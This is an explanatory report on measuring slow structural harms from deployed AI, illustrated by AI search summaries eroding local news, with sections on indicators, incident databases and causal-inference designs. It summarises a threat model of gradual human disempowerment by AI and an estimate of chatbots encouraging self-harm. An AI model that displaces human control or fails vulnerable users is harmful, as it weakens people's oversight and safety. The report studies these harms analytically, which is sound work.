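# Detecting slow structural harms from deployed AI

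## What a slow structural harm is

Some harms from artificial intelligence (AI) arise even though every product involved works as its maker intended. Suppose a search engine that used to list links now answers questions with a short AI-written summary. A resident asks why the council is closing the swimming pool and gets a correct answer. The facts came from the local newspaper, but the resident no longer needs to visit its site, so the paper earns a little less from advertising. Over many thousands of such questions, the lost revenue adds up to a salary, and the paper lets its council reporter go. Nobody outside the town hall then reads the council's accounts, so no one notices when a councillor's brother-in-law gets a contract at twice the going rate.

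The town is invented, but newspapers did lose much of their income to earlier internet businesses, and economists later measured some of the consequences. It is still uncertain how far AI answers will have the same effect. The example is also hard to classify, because the only person who did anything wrong was the councillor, and he used no AI. The search engine gave a true answer, the reader saved a few minutes, and the editor balanced the books.

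### Misuse, accident and structure

Writers on AI risk used to sort harms into misuse, where a person uses the technology to do harm, such as faking a voice to defraud someone, and accidents, where the system behaves in a way nobody intended, such as a self-driving car misreading the road and crashing. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this division misses a great deal because it directs attention to the last step before the harm. They added a third category, structure, for the ways a technology changes the incentives and surroundings in which people make decisions. Their examples include markets that tip towards monopoly because AI favours large firms, and workers who lose their jobs because machines have become the cheaper option.

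Their historical example is the railways before the First World War. According to one interpretation of 1914, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. But the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them, so an analyst looking only for misuse and accidents would have overlooked them.

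Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish structural harms from misuse and accidents by imagining a change in one agent's behaviour. Deterring a fraudster or making an engineer more careful lowers the risk of the particular harm that person might cause. When the cause is structural, the risk barely changes, because someone else will do much the same thing. They compare it to an avalanche, where asking how the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

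The newspaper example passes this test only with a qualification. If one search engine dropped its summaries, readers could take the same questions to a rival's chatbot, and the paper would lose them anyway. But unlike one skier among hundreds, a company that handles most of a country's searches might restore a good part of the traffic by itself. The harm would then be structural in how it came about, even though a single firm could remedy much of it.

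Later work keeps the third heading, under varying names. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind plan for the safety of artificial general intelligence, lists structural risks beside misuse, mistakes and misalignment (a system knowingly causing harm that its developer did not intend). It defines structural risks as harms from the interplay of many people, organisations or AI systems, which no change to one person's behaviour or one system's safety controls would have prevented. The plan does not cover these risks because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is poorly placed to supply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has a category of "systemic risks" that arise from widespread deployment across society and the economy. The EU's AI Act uses the same term more narrowly,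 for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

These headings overlap. Market pressure, for example, helped cause an accident in 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. As Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount, the car had detected the victim in time to brake, although commentators first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars.

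Because of such cases, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) treats structure as a perspective one can take on any risk, not as a fixed list of risks. On this view, one can ask how much incentives contributed to a given risk and how much changing them would reduce it, but it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. The paper does keep a loose group of "non-AI" risks, which are partly caused by AI but whose final harm need not involve it. The crooked council contract would belong in this group.

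Clarke later had doubts even about this, and wrote in the comments under the post that the abstraction was mostly unnecessary. Things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, often in combination, and it is enough to keep all of them in mind. Another passage in the comments lists the law's grades of fault, from intent through "oblique intent" (a known side effect), recklessness and negligence down to pure accident. This scale is useful because the word "structural" can suggest that nobody caused the harm. A company that has heard the publishers' complaints and launches its summaries anyway is producing a foreseen side effect, whether or not it has the right to launch them.

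In this report, a structural harm is one that arises because a technology changes incentives, prices or revenues across a market, without any system failing or anyone misusing one. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, takes a broader view and holds that most AI risks have structural underpinnings, with indirect causal paths. That may well be right, but a term that covers most risks is too broad for an investigator to know what to measure.

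### Lost revenue and lost public benefit

That definition leaves open which of the losses in the example count as harm. Economists have an older term for this, externality, which means a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to a transaction and that the price leaves out. Factory smoke is the textbook case, because the neighbours breathe it and neither the factory nor its customers pay for that. In the International Monetary Fund explainer *What Are Externalities?*, Helbling (2010) counts externalities among the main reasons governments intervene in the economy.

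Not every loss to a bystander is of this sort. If a better bakery opens across the road, the old baker loses customers and may have to close, although he had no part in the new bakery's sales. Economists call this a pecuniary externality, meaning a loss that reaches others only through prices or lost custom. They do not usually count it as a market failure, because his rival and former customers gain what he loses. *A Tale of Two Externalities*, a free-market column, argues that an effect on third parties is necessary for a market failure but not sufficient.

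The newspaper's lost advertising looks much like the baker's lost custom. Suppose the paper loses $60,000 a year in advertising and drops a reporter who cost the same. The advertisers spend their $60,000 elsewhere, perhaps with the search engine, and the reporter finds other work, so money and labour have only moved. But suppose the reporter had also kept officials from wasting $200,000 a year by attending council meetings. The residents lose that sum, and nobody took it into account when the reader searched, the advertiser moved its budget or the editor cut the post. If the reporter had been saving the town only $5,000 a year, cutting the post would have cost the public very little.

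The scrutiny was a beneficial externality. Residents who never bought the paper gained as much from honest accounts as subscribers did, and advertisers paid for it without meaning to. The candidate structural harm is therefore the loss of this public benefit, rather than the publisher's loss of revenue that causes it.

The newspaper's case differs from the baker's because the search engine's answer relies on the newspaper's own reporting, whereas the rival bakery does not use the old baker's bread. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI companies' unpaid use of creative work produces an externality even where courts find it lawful, because it may cut creators' income and weaken the incentive to create. A publisher could make the same argument about search engine summaries. That would support a claim to payment, but it would not settle whether the town is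 worse off.

Faivre and Cen make a distinction about jobs much like the one between the publisher and the town. When a firm replaces workers with AI, that is not in itself an externality, but if it happens widely, it may have spillovers, such as a fall in payroll-tax receipts just when more people need public support.

### The creative-destruction objection

Economists use the term "creative destruction" for new products ruining old firms but, on the whole, leaving people better off. Anyone who calls the newspaper's decline a harm has to consider whether it is an example of this. History has many others, such as machines taking over weaving, laundry and arithmetic, work that few people want back. If we counted every incumbent's losses as harm, we would have to call nearly every useful invention harmful.

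The objection is also right that publishers are more likely to be heard than the people who benefit from instant answers. Publishers are few, know exactly what they have lost, and are unusually well placed to publicise it, while those who benefit save only a few minutes each and don't speak up. In the old arrangement, car dealers and estate agents funded scrutiny of local government only incidentally, by advertising in newspapers, and there is no reason to think this produced the right amount of scrutiny. AI might make oversight easier if a resident can have a chatbot go through 400 pages of council accounts in a minute.

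Answering the objection requires showing that the public benefit itself fell. Lost revenue and layoffs do not establish this, since the newspaper may have cut its horoscope and kept its council reporter. The answer must also show that nothing else, such as a non-profit newsroom, a stricter auditor or a resident's newsletter, replaced what the newspaper used to do. Both claims depend on the counterfactual (what would have happened without the product), which cannot be observed in a town that has AI search.

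Even then, the users' gains might outweigh the loss. This is the hardest part to settle, because neither the gains nor the loss has a market price. Searchers do not pay for the answers, and residents never paid the full value of the scrutiny. The gains and the loss may also fall on different people. Millions of searchers across a country could gain more in total than a few dozen towns lose, and those towns would still have worse government than before.

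### Why such harms are hard to see

No single step in the newspaper's decline would alarm anyone, because none involves an incident to investigate or a victim with a complaint. A reader who does not click through has lost nothing, and an editor who leaves a vacancy unfilled has made an ordinary budget decision.

The effects also come late. A newspaper can survive for some years on savings and loyal subscribers before it stops covering the local council, and the council may not start to misbehave as soon as the coverage ends. By the time it does, the reporter most likely to have exposed it has already left. When an institution that produces information declines, some of the evidence of the resulting harm is lost too. All this lengthens the detection lag, the time between the start of a harm and the first credible causal evidence of it. Kilian gives an example from social media, where nobody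 was considering the effects of recommendation algorithms on voting and teenage suicide until the algorithms had become fairly sophisticated.

Slow structural harms also tend to have many contributors. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) describes systemic harm as coming from the actions of many agents and from diffuse changes in the world, rather than from a single agent or acute event. The newspaper may have lost readers to social networks and classified advertising to specialist websites before any AI summary appeared, and its owner may have loaded it with debt. Each of these parties can truthfully say that the others contributed. Attribution, or establishing how much of the change a given cause produced, is therefore a research problem in its own right. Faivre and Cen report a similar difficulty with jobs, where displacement by AI is hard to distinguish from ordinary productivity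 growth.

### Gradual disempowerment

The broadest version of this worry applies the same reasoning to whole economies and states instead of one town. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its institutions even if no AI system seizes power.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also need people's labour, and Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence does much to keep them serving human interests, without people noticing. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and for over a century about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour. Consumers have money to spend mainly because employers need their labour.

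If AI can do the same work better or more cheaply, firms and governments face pressure to use it, and those that refuse fall behind. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens than one funded by taxes on their wages. Companies that get rich from AI can spend their money on influencing law and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse. As in the newspaper example, but on a far larger scale, the public benefited from a dependence that nobody designed, and people lose that benefit when the dependence ends.

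The milder form of the scenario is harder to detect. In this form, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people remain well off in absolute terms while their share of economic influence shrinks. Strong growth hides the shift, and the usual economic statistics would look excellent throughout. In the more extreme form, people struggle to afford basic necessities in an economy that is rich on paper.

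Kulveit and colleagues also respond to the argument from creative destruction. They argue that earlier machines automated narrow tasks and left people free to move into more complex work, whereas AI may compete with people across nearly all cognitive work at once, leaving little to move into. This is a forecast, and evidence from past technologies can neither confirm it nor rule it out. Researchers today can observe only more modest effects. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies disempowerment in real chatbot use, and treats the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues as a more permanent, structural and pervasive form of this disempowerment.

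In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios describe a path to catastrophe but leave out how societies respond to a technology. People in them hardly reinterpret what is happening or organise against it, countries with different institutions do not diverge, and every feedback loop makes matters worse. Jedlička points to the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and to the screenwriters' union that bargained over AI in 2023. The European Union, with its stronger employment protection, might absorb a shock to jobs that would cause far more conflict elsewhere.

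The criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it. They answer that people would not necessarily do so, because pressure on one system spills over into the others. If people tried to use the state to protect their economic position, companies that gain from replacing them would use their growing wealth to influence the state. This explains why resistance might fail, but not how often it would. But the Luddites are weak evidence that resistance works, since Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived.

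The objection matters when measuring a structural harm now, whichever side is right about the distant future. Publishers can sue, charge for access or sell licences. Councils can publish their accounts in a form that outsiders can check, and residents can start a newsletter. An observer who records only closures and redundancies will see decline even in towns where people have already found another way to watch the council.

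## Tracing the path to harm and choosing indicators

An investigator can write down the causal chain from a product's release to what an institution does for the public, then choose a measure for each link, to find out, for example, whether anyone still watches a town's council.

### Writing out the chain

In the newspaper example, the chain has six links: the release of AI answers, readers' clicks, the paper's revenue, its staff, its coverage and the council's conduct. The effect may stop at any of them, so the investigator notes beside each one what would break the chain there, such as a new source of revenue or another institution that takes over the work.

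*From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) proposes a similar exercise for regulators. For each category of harm, regulators would set out the causal pathways, the points where they could intervene, how the effect varies between groups, and what evidence would distinguish competing explanations. I would not skip the last item, because without it almost any bad news about newspapers could be taken as evidence for the causal chain.

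The path to harm stops at an early step if readers do not reach a newspaper through search. For example, a newspaper whose readers open its newsletter every morning loses little when a search engine changes its results page. Some members of the Institute for Nonprofit News (INN), an American network of nonprofit newsrooms, may be in this position, since INN (2026) reports that its members' median web traffic and newsletter subscriptions are still rising.

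Lost visits also do little damage if other money replaces the advertising revenue. Rebuild Local News, a coalition that campaigns for public support of local journalism, counts six states whose laws directed more than $129 million to local reporters between 2020 and 2025. Illinois awarded over $4 million in tax credits, which supported more than 260 jobs at 120 outlets. That is about $15,000 a job, well short of a salary, and some of the outlets would have kept their reporters anyway. Revenue can also disappear for reasons unrelated to readers. *The State of Local News 2025* (2025), an annual survey from Northwestern University's Local News Initiative, reports that the Aurelia Star in Iowa closed after the county board voted to stop placing public notices in it.

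An owner who is short of money can cut printing days or close a press before dismissing reporters. But AI may also affect staffing directly. *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI* (Keierleber, 2026) reports that the newspaper company's executives told employees that local journalism was no longer a viable business model. If an owner expects AI to produce the site's content for less money, reporters may lose their jobs even where traffic has held up. The causal chain then needs a second branch from AI directly to staffing, or the investigator will blame lost traffic for cuts that had another cause.

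Further along the path to harm, a smaller staff may still protect the most important coverage, up to a point. The Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026) reports that the Southern Illinoisan has three news reporters for an area the size of Massachusetts and New Jersey combined. A substitute, the nonprofit Southern Illinois Source, began there in October 2026 with a $100,000 grant and plans to employ students and freelancers. Nationally, about 300 new outlets have opened in five years. But more than 90% of digital-only local news sites are in metropolitan counties, while almost 80% of counties without local news are mainly rural. A national count of start-ups is therefore a poor indicator of whether anyone has replaced the reporter in a particular town.

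Even rough numbers make the chain more useful. Suppose AI answers cut a newspaper's visits from search by 30%, search supplies 40% of its visits, and online advertising supplies 25% of its revenue. If advertising income falls in step with visits, the paper loses 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.25, or 3% of its revenue. In a newsroom of ten, a proportionate cut would be about a third of one post. Because newsrooms cut whole posts, staffing may not change for a few years, until the paper cuts a full post. Industry analysts expected newspaper revenue to fall about 5% in 2026, mostly because of weak print advertising and slowing digital growth. An observer who saw only the total decline would struggle to identify the 3% caused by AI answers.

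### A measure for each link

The next step is to find a measure for each link and identify who has the data. The index that Rebuild Local News produces with Muck Rack, a company that keeps a database of journalists and their articles, is one of the few sources of county-level data on staffing and output. *New Local Journalist Index Reveals 2026 Data on Local News Crisis* (Rebuild Local News, 2026) puts the national average at 7.8 "local journalist equivalents" per 100,000 residents, adjusted for part-time work and for journalists who write for several outlets.

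The table sets out possible measures for local news. Nobody has established the lags for AI search, so the timings are rough judgements.

| Link | Measure | Who holds the data | How early it moves | What else could move it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Share of searches that show an AI answer | Search companies; firms that sample results pages | At once | Changes in what people search for |
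| User behaviour | Clicks from search; page views | Search companies and publishers; Comscore for large papers | Days to months | Social media, paywalls, a quiet year for news |
| Revenue | Advertising and subscription income | Publishers; accounts of listed chains | Months | Recession, falling print advertising, lost public notices |
| Staff | Newspaper jobs; journalists per 100,000 residents | Bureau of Labor Statistics; Muck Rack and Rebuild Local News | A year or more | Mergers, owners' debts, tax credits |
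| Output | Stories on schools, health or council business | Muck Rack; newspaper archives | Soon after staffing | Changes in how researchers identify local stories |
| Output (closure) | Counties with no local news source | Local News Initiative | Years | Newsprint prices, retiring owners |
| Public outcome | Municipal borrowing costs, contract prices, corruption cases | Bond markets, councils, courts | Years | Interest rates, the local economy, prosecutors' priorities |

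Newspaper closure has its own row because many people use it as an indicator, but it is a poor measure of output. A newspaper can stop covering the council long before it closes, and when Craigslist took newspapers' classified advertising, staff numbers fell but the number of newspapers did not.

The earliest data are mostly private. Search companies know how often people click, and each publisher knows its own traffic, but outsiders see only some of this data. According to the Local News Initiative's *Methodology*, fewer than 10% of the newspapers in its database pay for independent circulation audits, and the audited figures for large dailies are often at least a year out of date. No widely accepted, easily accessible system tracks online readership for the thousands of small papers.

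The Local News Initiative found that monthly page views at the 100 largest papers tracked by the analytics firm Comscore had fallen by more than 45% on average over four years. Page views grew at only 11 of them. That figure excludes small weeklies, which are often a county's last source of news. The job figures cover more papers but arrive late. A report published in 2025 had to use the Bureau of Labor Statistics' count for 2024, which was 91,550 newspaper jobs, 7% fewer than the year before.

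### What makes a good indicator

An indicator needs to give advance warning, so it should be a leading indicator, which moves before the harm occurs, rather than a lagging one, which moves only afterwards. The Local News Initiative tries to gain time by modelling. Its watch list contains 249 counties that have a single local news source and, by its estimate, a greater than 40% chance of losing it within ten years. The list could help researchers decide where to look first, but it would not show that AI caused a loss, because the model is based on characteristics shared by existing news deserts, which tend to be poor and rural.

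An indicator should also be specific, meaning that it responds to the suspected cause and to little else. The number of US counties without a local news source rose by 26 in the latest year, to 238, the largest annual increase in records going back at least five years. AI answers were spreading at the time, but the price of newsprint also rose nearly 18% that year, about five times general inflation, and some owners of small papers retired without finding a buyer. Newsprint prices and retirements fit the closures of small print weeklies at least as well as AI answers do.

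Good coverage means that the data include the places where the harm would occur. But widening coverage can make new figures incomparable with older ones. The Local News Initiative's *Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026) explains that researchers included commercial television news for the first time in the 2026 edition. Anyone comparing that edition's total number of news outlets with earlier totals has to remove the television stations first.

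An indicator needs a baseline from before the product's release, because nobody can collect one afterwards. Pew Research Center (2026) provides one for Americans' attention to local news. Its measure stood at 37% in 2016, 22% in January 2024 and 21% in December 2025. Almost all of the fall came before Google put AI summaries in its ordinary search results. Without the 2024 figure, a reader might blame AI search for the whole fall. The journalist index lacks a usable baseline from before release. Its average fell from 8.2 to 7.8 in a year, but the method changed in between, and its producers treat 2026 as a new baseline. By then AI answers had been in search results for about two years.

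Finally, an indicator should be hard to game. A publisher can raise page views with misleading headlines, and anyone can raise a count of local stories or websites with automated text. Patch, a network of local sites, grew from just under 2,000 sites in 2024 to more than 11,000 in 2025, which a simple count would have recorded as a large increase in local journalism. The Local News Initiative found original local reporting on only 535 of them. Its researchers used a program to collect each site's ten most recent stories, and they counted a site as active only if at least two were original reports from the past month.

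These criteria conflict. Clicks change soon after the results page does, but they are far from the public harm, and a reader who gets a good answer without clicking may be better off. Corruption cases are much closer to the harm, but they have many causes and could move in either direction. With fewer reporters, officials may steal more while fewer of them are caught, so the number of cases could fall as corruption rises. Other late measures are similarly hard to interpret. Rebuild Local News reports that states with fewer journalists face municipal borrowing costs about 17% above average, but places with few journalists also tend to be poorer, which could itself raise borrowing costs.

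I doubt that any one measure can satisfy all five criteria. We can learn more by measuring several neighbouring links in the chain, because clicks should fall before revenue and revenue before staffing, with the largest falls at the papers that depended most on search. If a paper dismissed its reporters while its traffic and income were steady, lost clicks were not the reason.

A precise metric can still measure the wrong thing. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) argues that people who assess AI's impact need to justify their choice of metrics, and gives the example of navigation apps, which optimised each driver's journey time. By sending traffic down local roads, the apps raised the average journey time and filled residential streets with cars, and it took years for anyone to address this. Similarly, a search company that measures only how quickly users get an answer will record an improvement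 even if the newspapers are harmed.

### Metrics for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues fear a much larger loss of human influence, and they propose ways to measure it in three domains. They concede that many social systems have no external reference point for judging how well those systems serve people.

- In the economy, they would track labour's share of GDP and a new "AI share", separate from both labour and capital. They also suggest measuring the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make, the scale of AI spending without supervision, and the distribution of wealth between AI-heavy and human-centred industries.
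- In culture, they would measure how much widely consumed content people create, how common and how deep relationships between people and AI are, and how culture spreads as AI use grows. They also want tests of whether models can influence people emotionally, write persuasively or invent new ideologies.
- In politics, they suggest the complexity of legislation as a proxy for whether people can understand it. They would also track AI's role in legal processes, policymaking and security services, and whether democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes.

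Labour's share of GDP has broad coverage, a baseline of more than a century, and is hard to game. But it responds late, and trade, union strength and housing prices can also affect it. AI's share of GDP would be more specific, but it is hard to define. Faivre and Cen describe the difficulty of separating AI-related activity from the rest, and ask whether electricity used for search results counts as AI-related if those results indirectly produce training data. Search advertisements shown beside AI answers are similarly hard to classify. Companies could also relabel their revenue once a tax or regulation depended on this measure.

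The share of corporate decisions that AI makes would measure the concern more directly, but I know of no organisation that holds the data, and a firm could keep the number low by having a manager sign whatever the system recommends. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) recommends a related measure, the human membership of the groups whose agreement settles a decision. It also suggests checking whether an organisation could restore human decision-making if necessary, which depends on keeping people with the right expertise. The second check seems to me the more promising early indicator, because an organisation may lose that expertise well before it discovers the need for it.

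Most of the cultural measures lack an early baseline, and researchers can count AI-written content only if they can recognise it. Data from real conversations can help. *Who's in Charge?* found that conversations with the potential to disempower users became more common over time in user feedback data, but the reasons for the increase are uncertain. For tractability, the study also covered only individual users, such as whether they hold inaccurate beliefs about reality. Old statutes give researchers a long baseline for measuring legal complexity, but laws can grow more complex for many reasons, and a citizen with a good chatbot may understand a complex law better than before.

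*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short online post, raises the more general objection that many proposed metrics record adoption without distinguishing uses that empower people from uses that disempower them. If programmers have AI write all their code, they may have lost control of their work or gained a very capable tool. The post suggests adding interviews and other social science research. Kulveit and colleagues list the same distinction among their open research questions, along with where the tipping points lie. They also want early warnings of feedback loops between domains, such as AI's growing use in lobbying, but such warnings would first need reliable measures in each domain.

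### Dividing harm by use

Measures of adoption are still useful as denominators. If reports of a harm double while use triples, each use has become less dangerous even though more people are being hurt. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) borrows this reasoning from epidemiology. It defines exposure as the opportunity for harm and estimates it separately from the harm. The change in risk between two periods is then the growth in harm divided by the growth in exposure.

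Their main example is the number of conversations in which American users sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. No source records this directly, so they combined several. They estimated that weekly US users of all chatbots rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million by December 2025. To these totals they applied OpenAI's figure that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. For the share of bad responses, they used OpenAI's test results, which implied a fall from about 60% to 8% over the two years.

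The estimated number of harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while the total number of relevant conversations rose from 4 million to 12 million. The risk per conversation therefore fell from 60% to 33%. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating", meaning that exposure is growing while harm per exposure falls. Allowing for uncertainty in the estimates, they gave that label a weight of only 58.6%, with 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating", meaning that exposure and harm per exposure are both rising.

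The result depends heavily on OpenAI's data. Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying the number of conversations by OpenAI's rate of bad responses, so the improvement per conversation was already in their inputs. They also assumed that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT, although ChatGPT's share of users was shrinking. Even so, the case shows that a rising count alone cannot establish whether a product is becoming more dangerous. The rate cannot replace the count either, since 1.6 million more conversations went badly in the second year even though the rate improved.

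For a structural harm, the denominator is harder to choose. A resident who has never used AI search still pays for the overpriced council contract, so counting users misses some of the people exposed. A better denominator might be the number of towns whose only newspaper relies on search for much of its traffic. The harm also doesn't grow evenly with use. The town may lose nothing after the newspaper's first thousand lost visits and lose its last reporter after a later thousand, yet harm per search could look tiny in both cases.

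### What incident databases miss

Mengesha and colleagues examined two public databases of AI incidents, both of which rely mainly on news reports. The AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, and the OECD's monitor held 9,218, along with 5,312 hazards that could have led to an incident. Before a harm enters either database, someone must detect it, recognise AI's part in it, record it and report it. The report must then be picked up and judged to be within the database's scope.

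The overpriced contract goes unreported because no one notices it. If an auditor finds it years later, it will be attributed to a dishonest councillor, not a search engine. Mengesha and colleagues rate slow, diffuse and systemic harms as the least likely to be included. Harm to local news is also hard to record because a database that depends on journalists will receive fewer reports as their numbers fall.

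Even for harms that people report, a few entries can make the count jump. In the self-harm case, the AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, but the estimated number of harms in those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries that described broad patterns, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its users.

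Better reporting rules would help only partly. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that threshold-based systems handle casualties and property damage more easily than diffuse or cumulative harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) similarly warns that officials who wait for evidence may neglect problems simply because they are hard to study.

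For harms that are too diffuse or private for individual reports, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys of how common the harm is and data from the companies that run the systems. If the evidence is too weak for even an order-of-magnitude estimate, they want analysts to say so and not treat missing data as evidence of safety. They also acknowledge that their method will not identify new ways for harm to arise.

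For local news, the company data would be clicks, and researchers could survey residents about where they learn about the council. But residents cannot report a contract they have never heard of, so measuring the last link also requires records such as audits and the prices councils pay.

### Dashboards of 2025 and 2026

Several groups now publish regular indicators of AI's effects. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) include the Canaries Dashboard, which tracks employment by workers' age and their occupation's exposure to AI. It draws monthly data from the anonymised records of the payroll company ADP, according to MeriTalk SLG's *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Launches AI Economic Indicators Platform*. Two companion dashboards track AI adoption and whether advances in AI are transforming the economy. Monthly payroll data show changes earlier than annual job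 counts, and comparing more exposed with less exposed occupations makes the measure more specific to AI. But the data cover only employers that use ADP, and job losses don't directly measure the loss of whatever the workers did for the public.

*Tracking AI Influence*, a website built around the idea of gradual disempowerment, collects economic, cultural and social indicators. It has the difficulty already described, that growing influence may be good or bad for people. *The AI Power Disparity Index* is a proposed composite measure of different groups' power to shape AI. A single score would be easy to follow over time, but it could stay level while one component worsened and another improved.

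The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) compares countries' laws, policies and civil society activity. It explicitly does not assess whether these measures work or how AI systems affect human rights, democratic governance or social outcomes. A country could therefore rise in the ranking while harms such as the loss of local newspapers get worse.

The local news surveys have the opposite gap, since they follow local news closely but do not isolate AI. Of these, the journalist index comes closest to measuring what the public receives. In the first quarter of 2026, it found no education stories naming a local community in 77% of counties and no local health coverage in 76%. These figures may overstate the absence. The researchers kept only the 181,949 of 4.2 million articles that had a confirmed local signal, so they could have missed a school board story that didn't name the town.

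Rebuild Local News and Muck Rack offer their full dataset to researchers, who could compare it with each county's exposure to AI search. Researchers would also need to know how many readers each local paper used to get from search, but publishers and search companies still hold most of those figures.

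## Showing that AI caused the change

Even if a newspaper's clicks, revenue and staff fall in the expected order after a search engine starts answering questions itself, they might have fallen without that change. Every research design therefore needs a way to estimate what would have happened without the product, such as a comparison with towns where it had not launched. The designs below are ordered roughly from strongest to weakest, although a careless experiment can be worse than a careful comparison of towns.

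### Randomised experiments and holdout groups

In a randomised experiment, chance decides who gets the product. If the groups are large enough, they will be alike in everything else, including things nobody measured, so any later difference between them beyond chance variation is the product's effect. A company can also launch the product but keep a random few per cent of users on the old version as a holdout group. Outsiders can sometimes run experiments without the company's help. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) used a browser extension to hide AI Overviews from randomly chosen users.

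The groups have to stay comparable, and uneven drop-out is a sign that they have not. Agarwal and Sen sent some other users to Google's conversational AI Mode, but so many of them uninstalled the extension or bypassed it that those results are only exploratory. A placebo test can reveal other differences between the groups. Hiding summaries should not affect searches that would not have produced one, so if the groups also click differently on those searches, something other than the summaries is affecting their clicks.

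Holdout users may also use the product, or a similar one, elsewhere. Someone who doesn't get AI summaries on their laptop may see them on a phone or ask a rival's chatbot, and the measured effect will then be too small. This may hardly matter over a few weeks, but it could spoil a holdout that has to run for years because the harm, such as a newspaper cutting its staff, takes that long to appear.

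### Staggered release and difference-in-differences

Companies often launch a product in some places before others, without choosing the order at random. Craigslist, for example, reached American cities on different dates, and Google made AI Overviews a default part of search in the United States in May 2024 but only began doing so in the European Union in early 2025. Difference-in-differences uses the places still waiting for the product as the comparison group.

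Take a product that launches in some towns and not in others. In the launch towns, average monthly visits to the local newspaper's site fall from 100 to 70 over a year. In the other towns they fall from 100 to 90. The fall of 10 in the other towns stands for everything else that was going on, such as a quiet year for news. By this reasoning the launch towns would have ended the year at 90 without the product, so the estimated effect is a loss of 20 visits:

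(70 − 100) − (90 − 100) = −30 + 10 = −20

The calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the product, visits in both groups would have changed by the same amount. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) adds a less obvious assumption, that the product has no effect before it launches. A publisher who reads about the launch and freezes hiring six months before it would violate this assumption.

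Data from the year before the launch can change this estimate. If visits had fallen from 130 to 100 in the launch towns and from 110 to 100 elsewhere, the launch towns were already losing 20 more visits a year than the others. They lost 20 more in the launch year too, so the product may have done nothing. Perhaps the company launched first in places where people were already giving up newspapers for their phones. The estimate can also be too low. If visits had held steady in the launch towns while falling by 10 elsewhere, the launch towns might have stayed at 100 without the product, and its true effect would be a loss of 30.

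Researchers therefore check whether the groups followed parallel trends beforehand. Roth and colleagues warn that these checks often miss differences large enough to matter, and recommend also working out how large a departure from parallel trends would overturn the result.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, did both for AI Overviews. They compared search visits to English Wikipedia articles, many of whose readers are American, with visits to the same articles in German and French. Before the launch, the average English article in the German comparison had about 4,200 search visits a month, and its German version had about 620. If both had lost 10%, the English article would have lost about 360 more visits a month than the German one, which would have looked like a large effect even though there was none. The researchers therefore compared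 proportional changes.

They estimated that AI Overviews reduced English search traffic by 5.45% relative to German and 4.82% relative to French. When they tested a false launch date of March 2024, two months early, they found no significant effect, as they should. Their result also held under departures from parallel trends of up to 40% of the largest earlier swing for German and 35% for French, which is not a wide margin. They had only five months of data from before the launch, too few to check whether English and German readers normally behave differently in summer.

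The size of the estimate also depends on the comparison group. The estimated loss was 16.53% in a comparison with Japanese articles over a shorter period. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan take this only as support for the direction of the effect, because the Japanese edition's audience is so different.

### Places treated at different dates

An older version of the method, the two-way fixed effects estimator, can give misleading estimates when launches are staggered. This regression gives each place its own baseline and each period a shock common to all places. When there are several launch dates, it averages many small comparisons, some of which use a town that already had the product as the control for a town that has just received it. Econometricians call these "forbidden comparisons".

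In an invented example, early towns get the product at the start of year 1, late towns get it at the start of year 2, and nothing else affects visits.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early towns | 100 | 90 | 70 |
| Late towns | 100 | 100 | 90 |

In year 1, the early towns lose 10 visits and the late towns lose none, which correctly gives an effect of −10. In year 2, the late towns lose 10, but the early towns lose another 20 because the effect is still growing. If the early towns are the comparison group, the estimate for the late towns is −10 − (−20), or +10, as though the product had increased their visits. With equal numbers of early and late towns, the regression averages −10 and +10 and gives an effect of zero, although every town lost visits.

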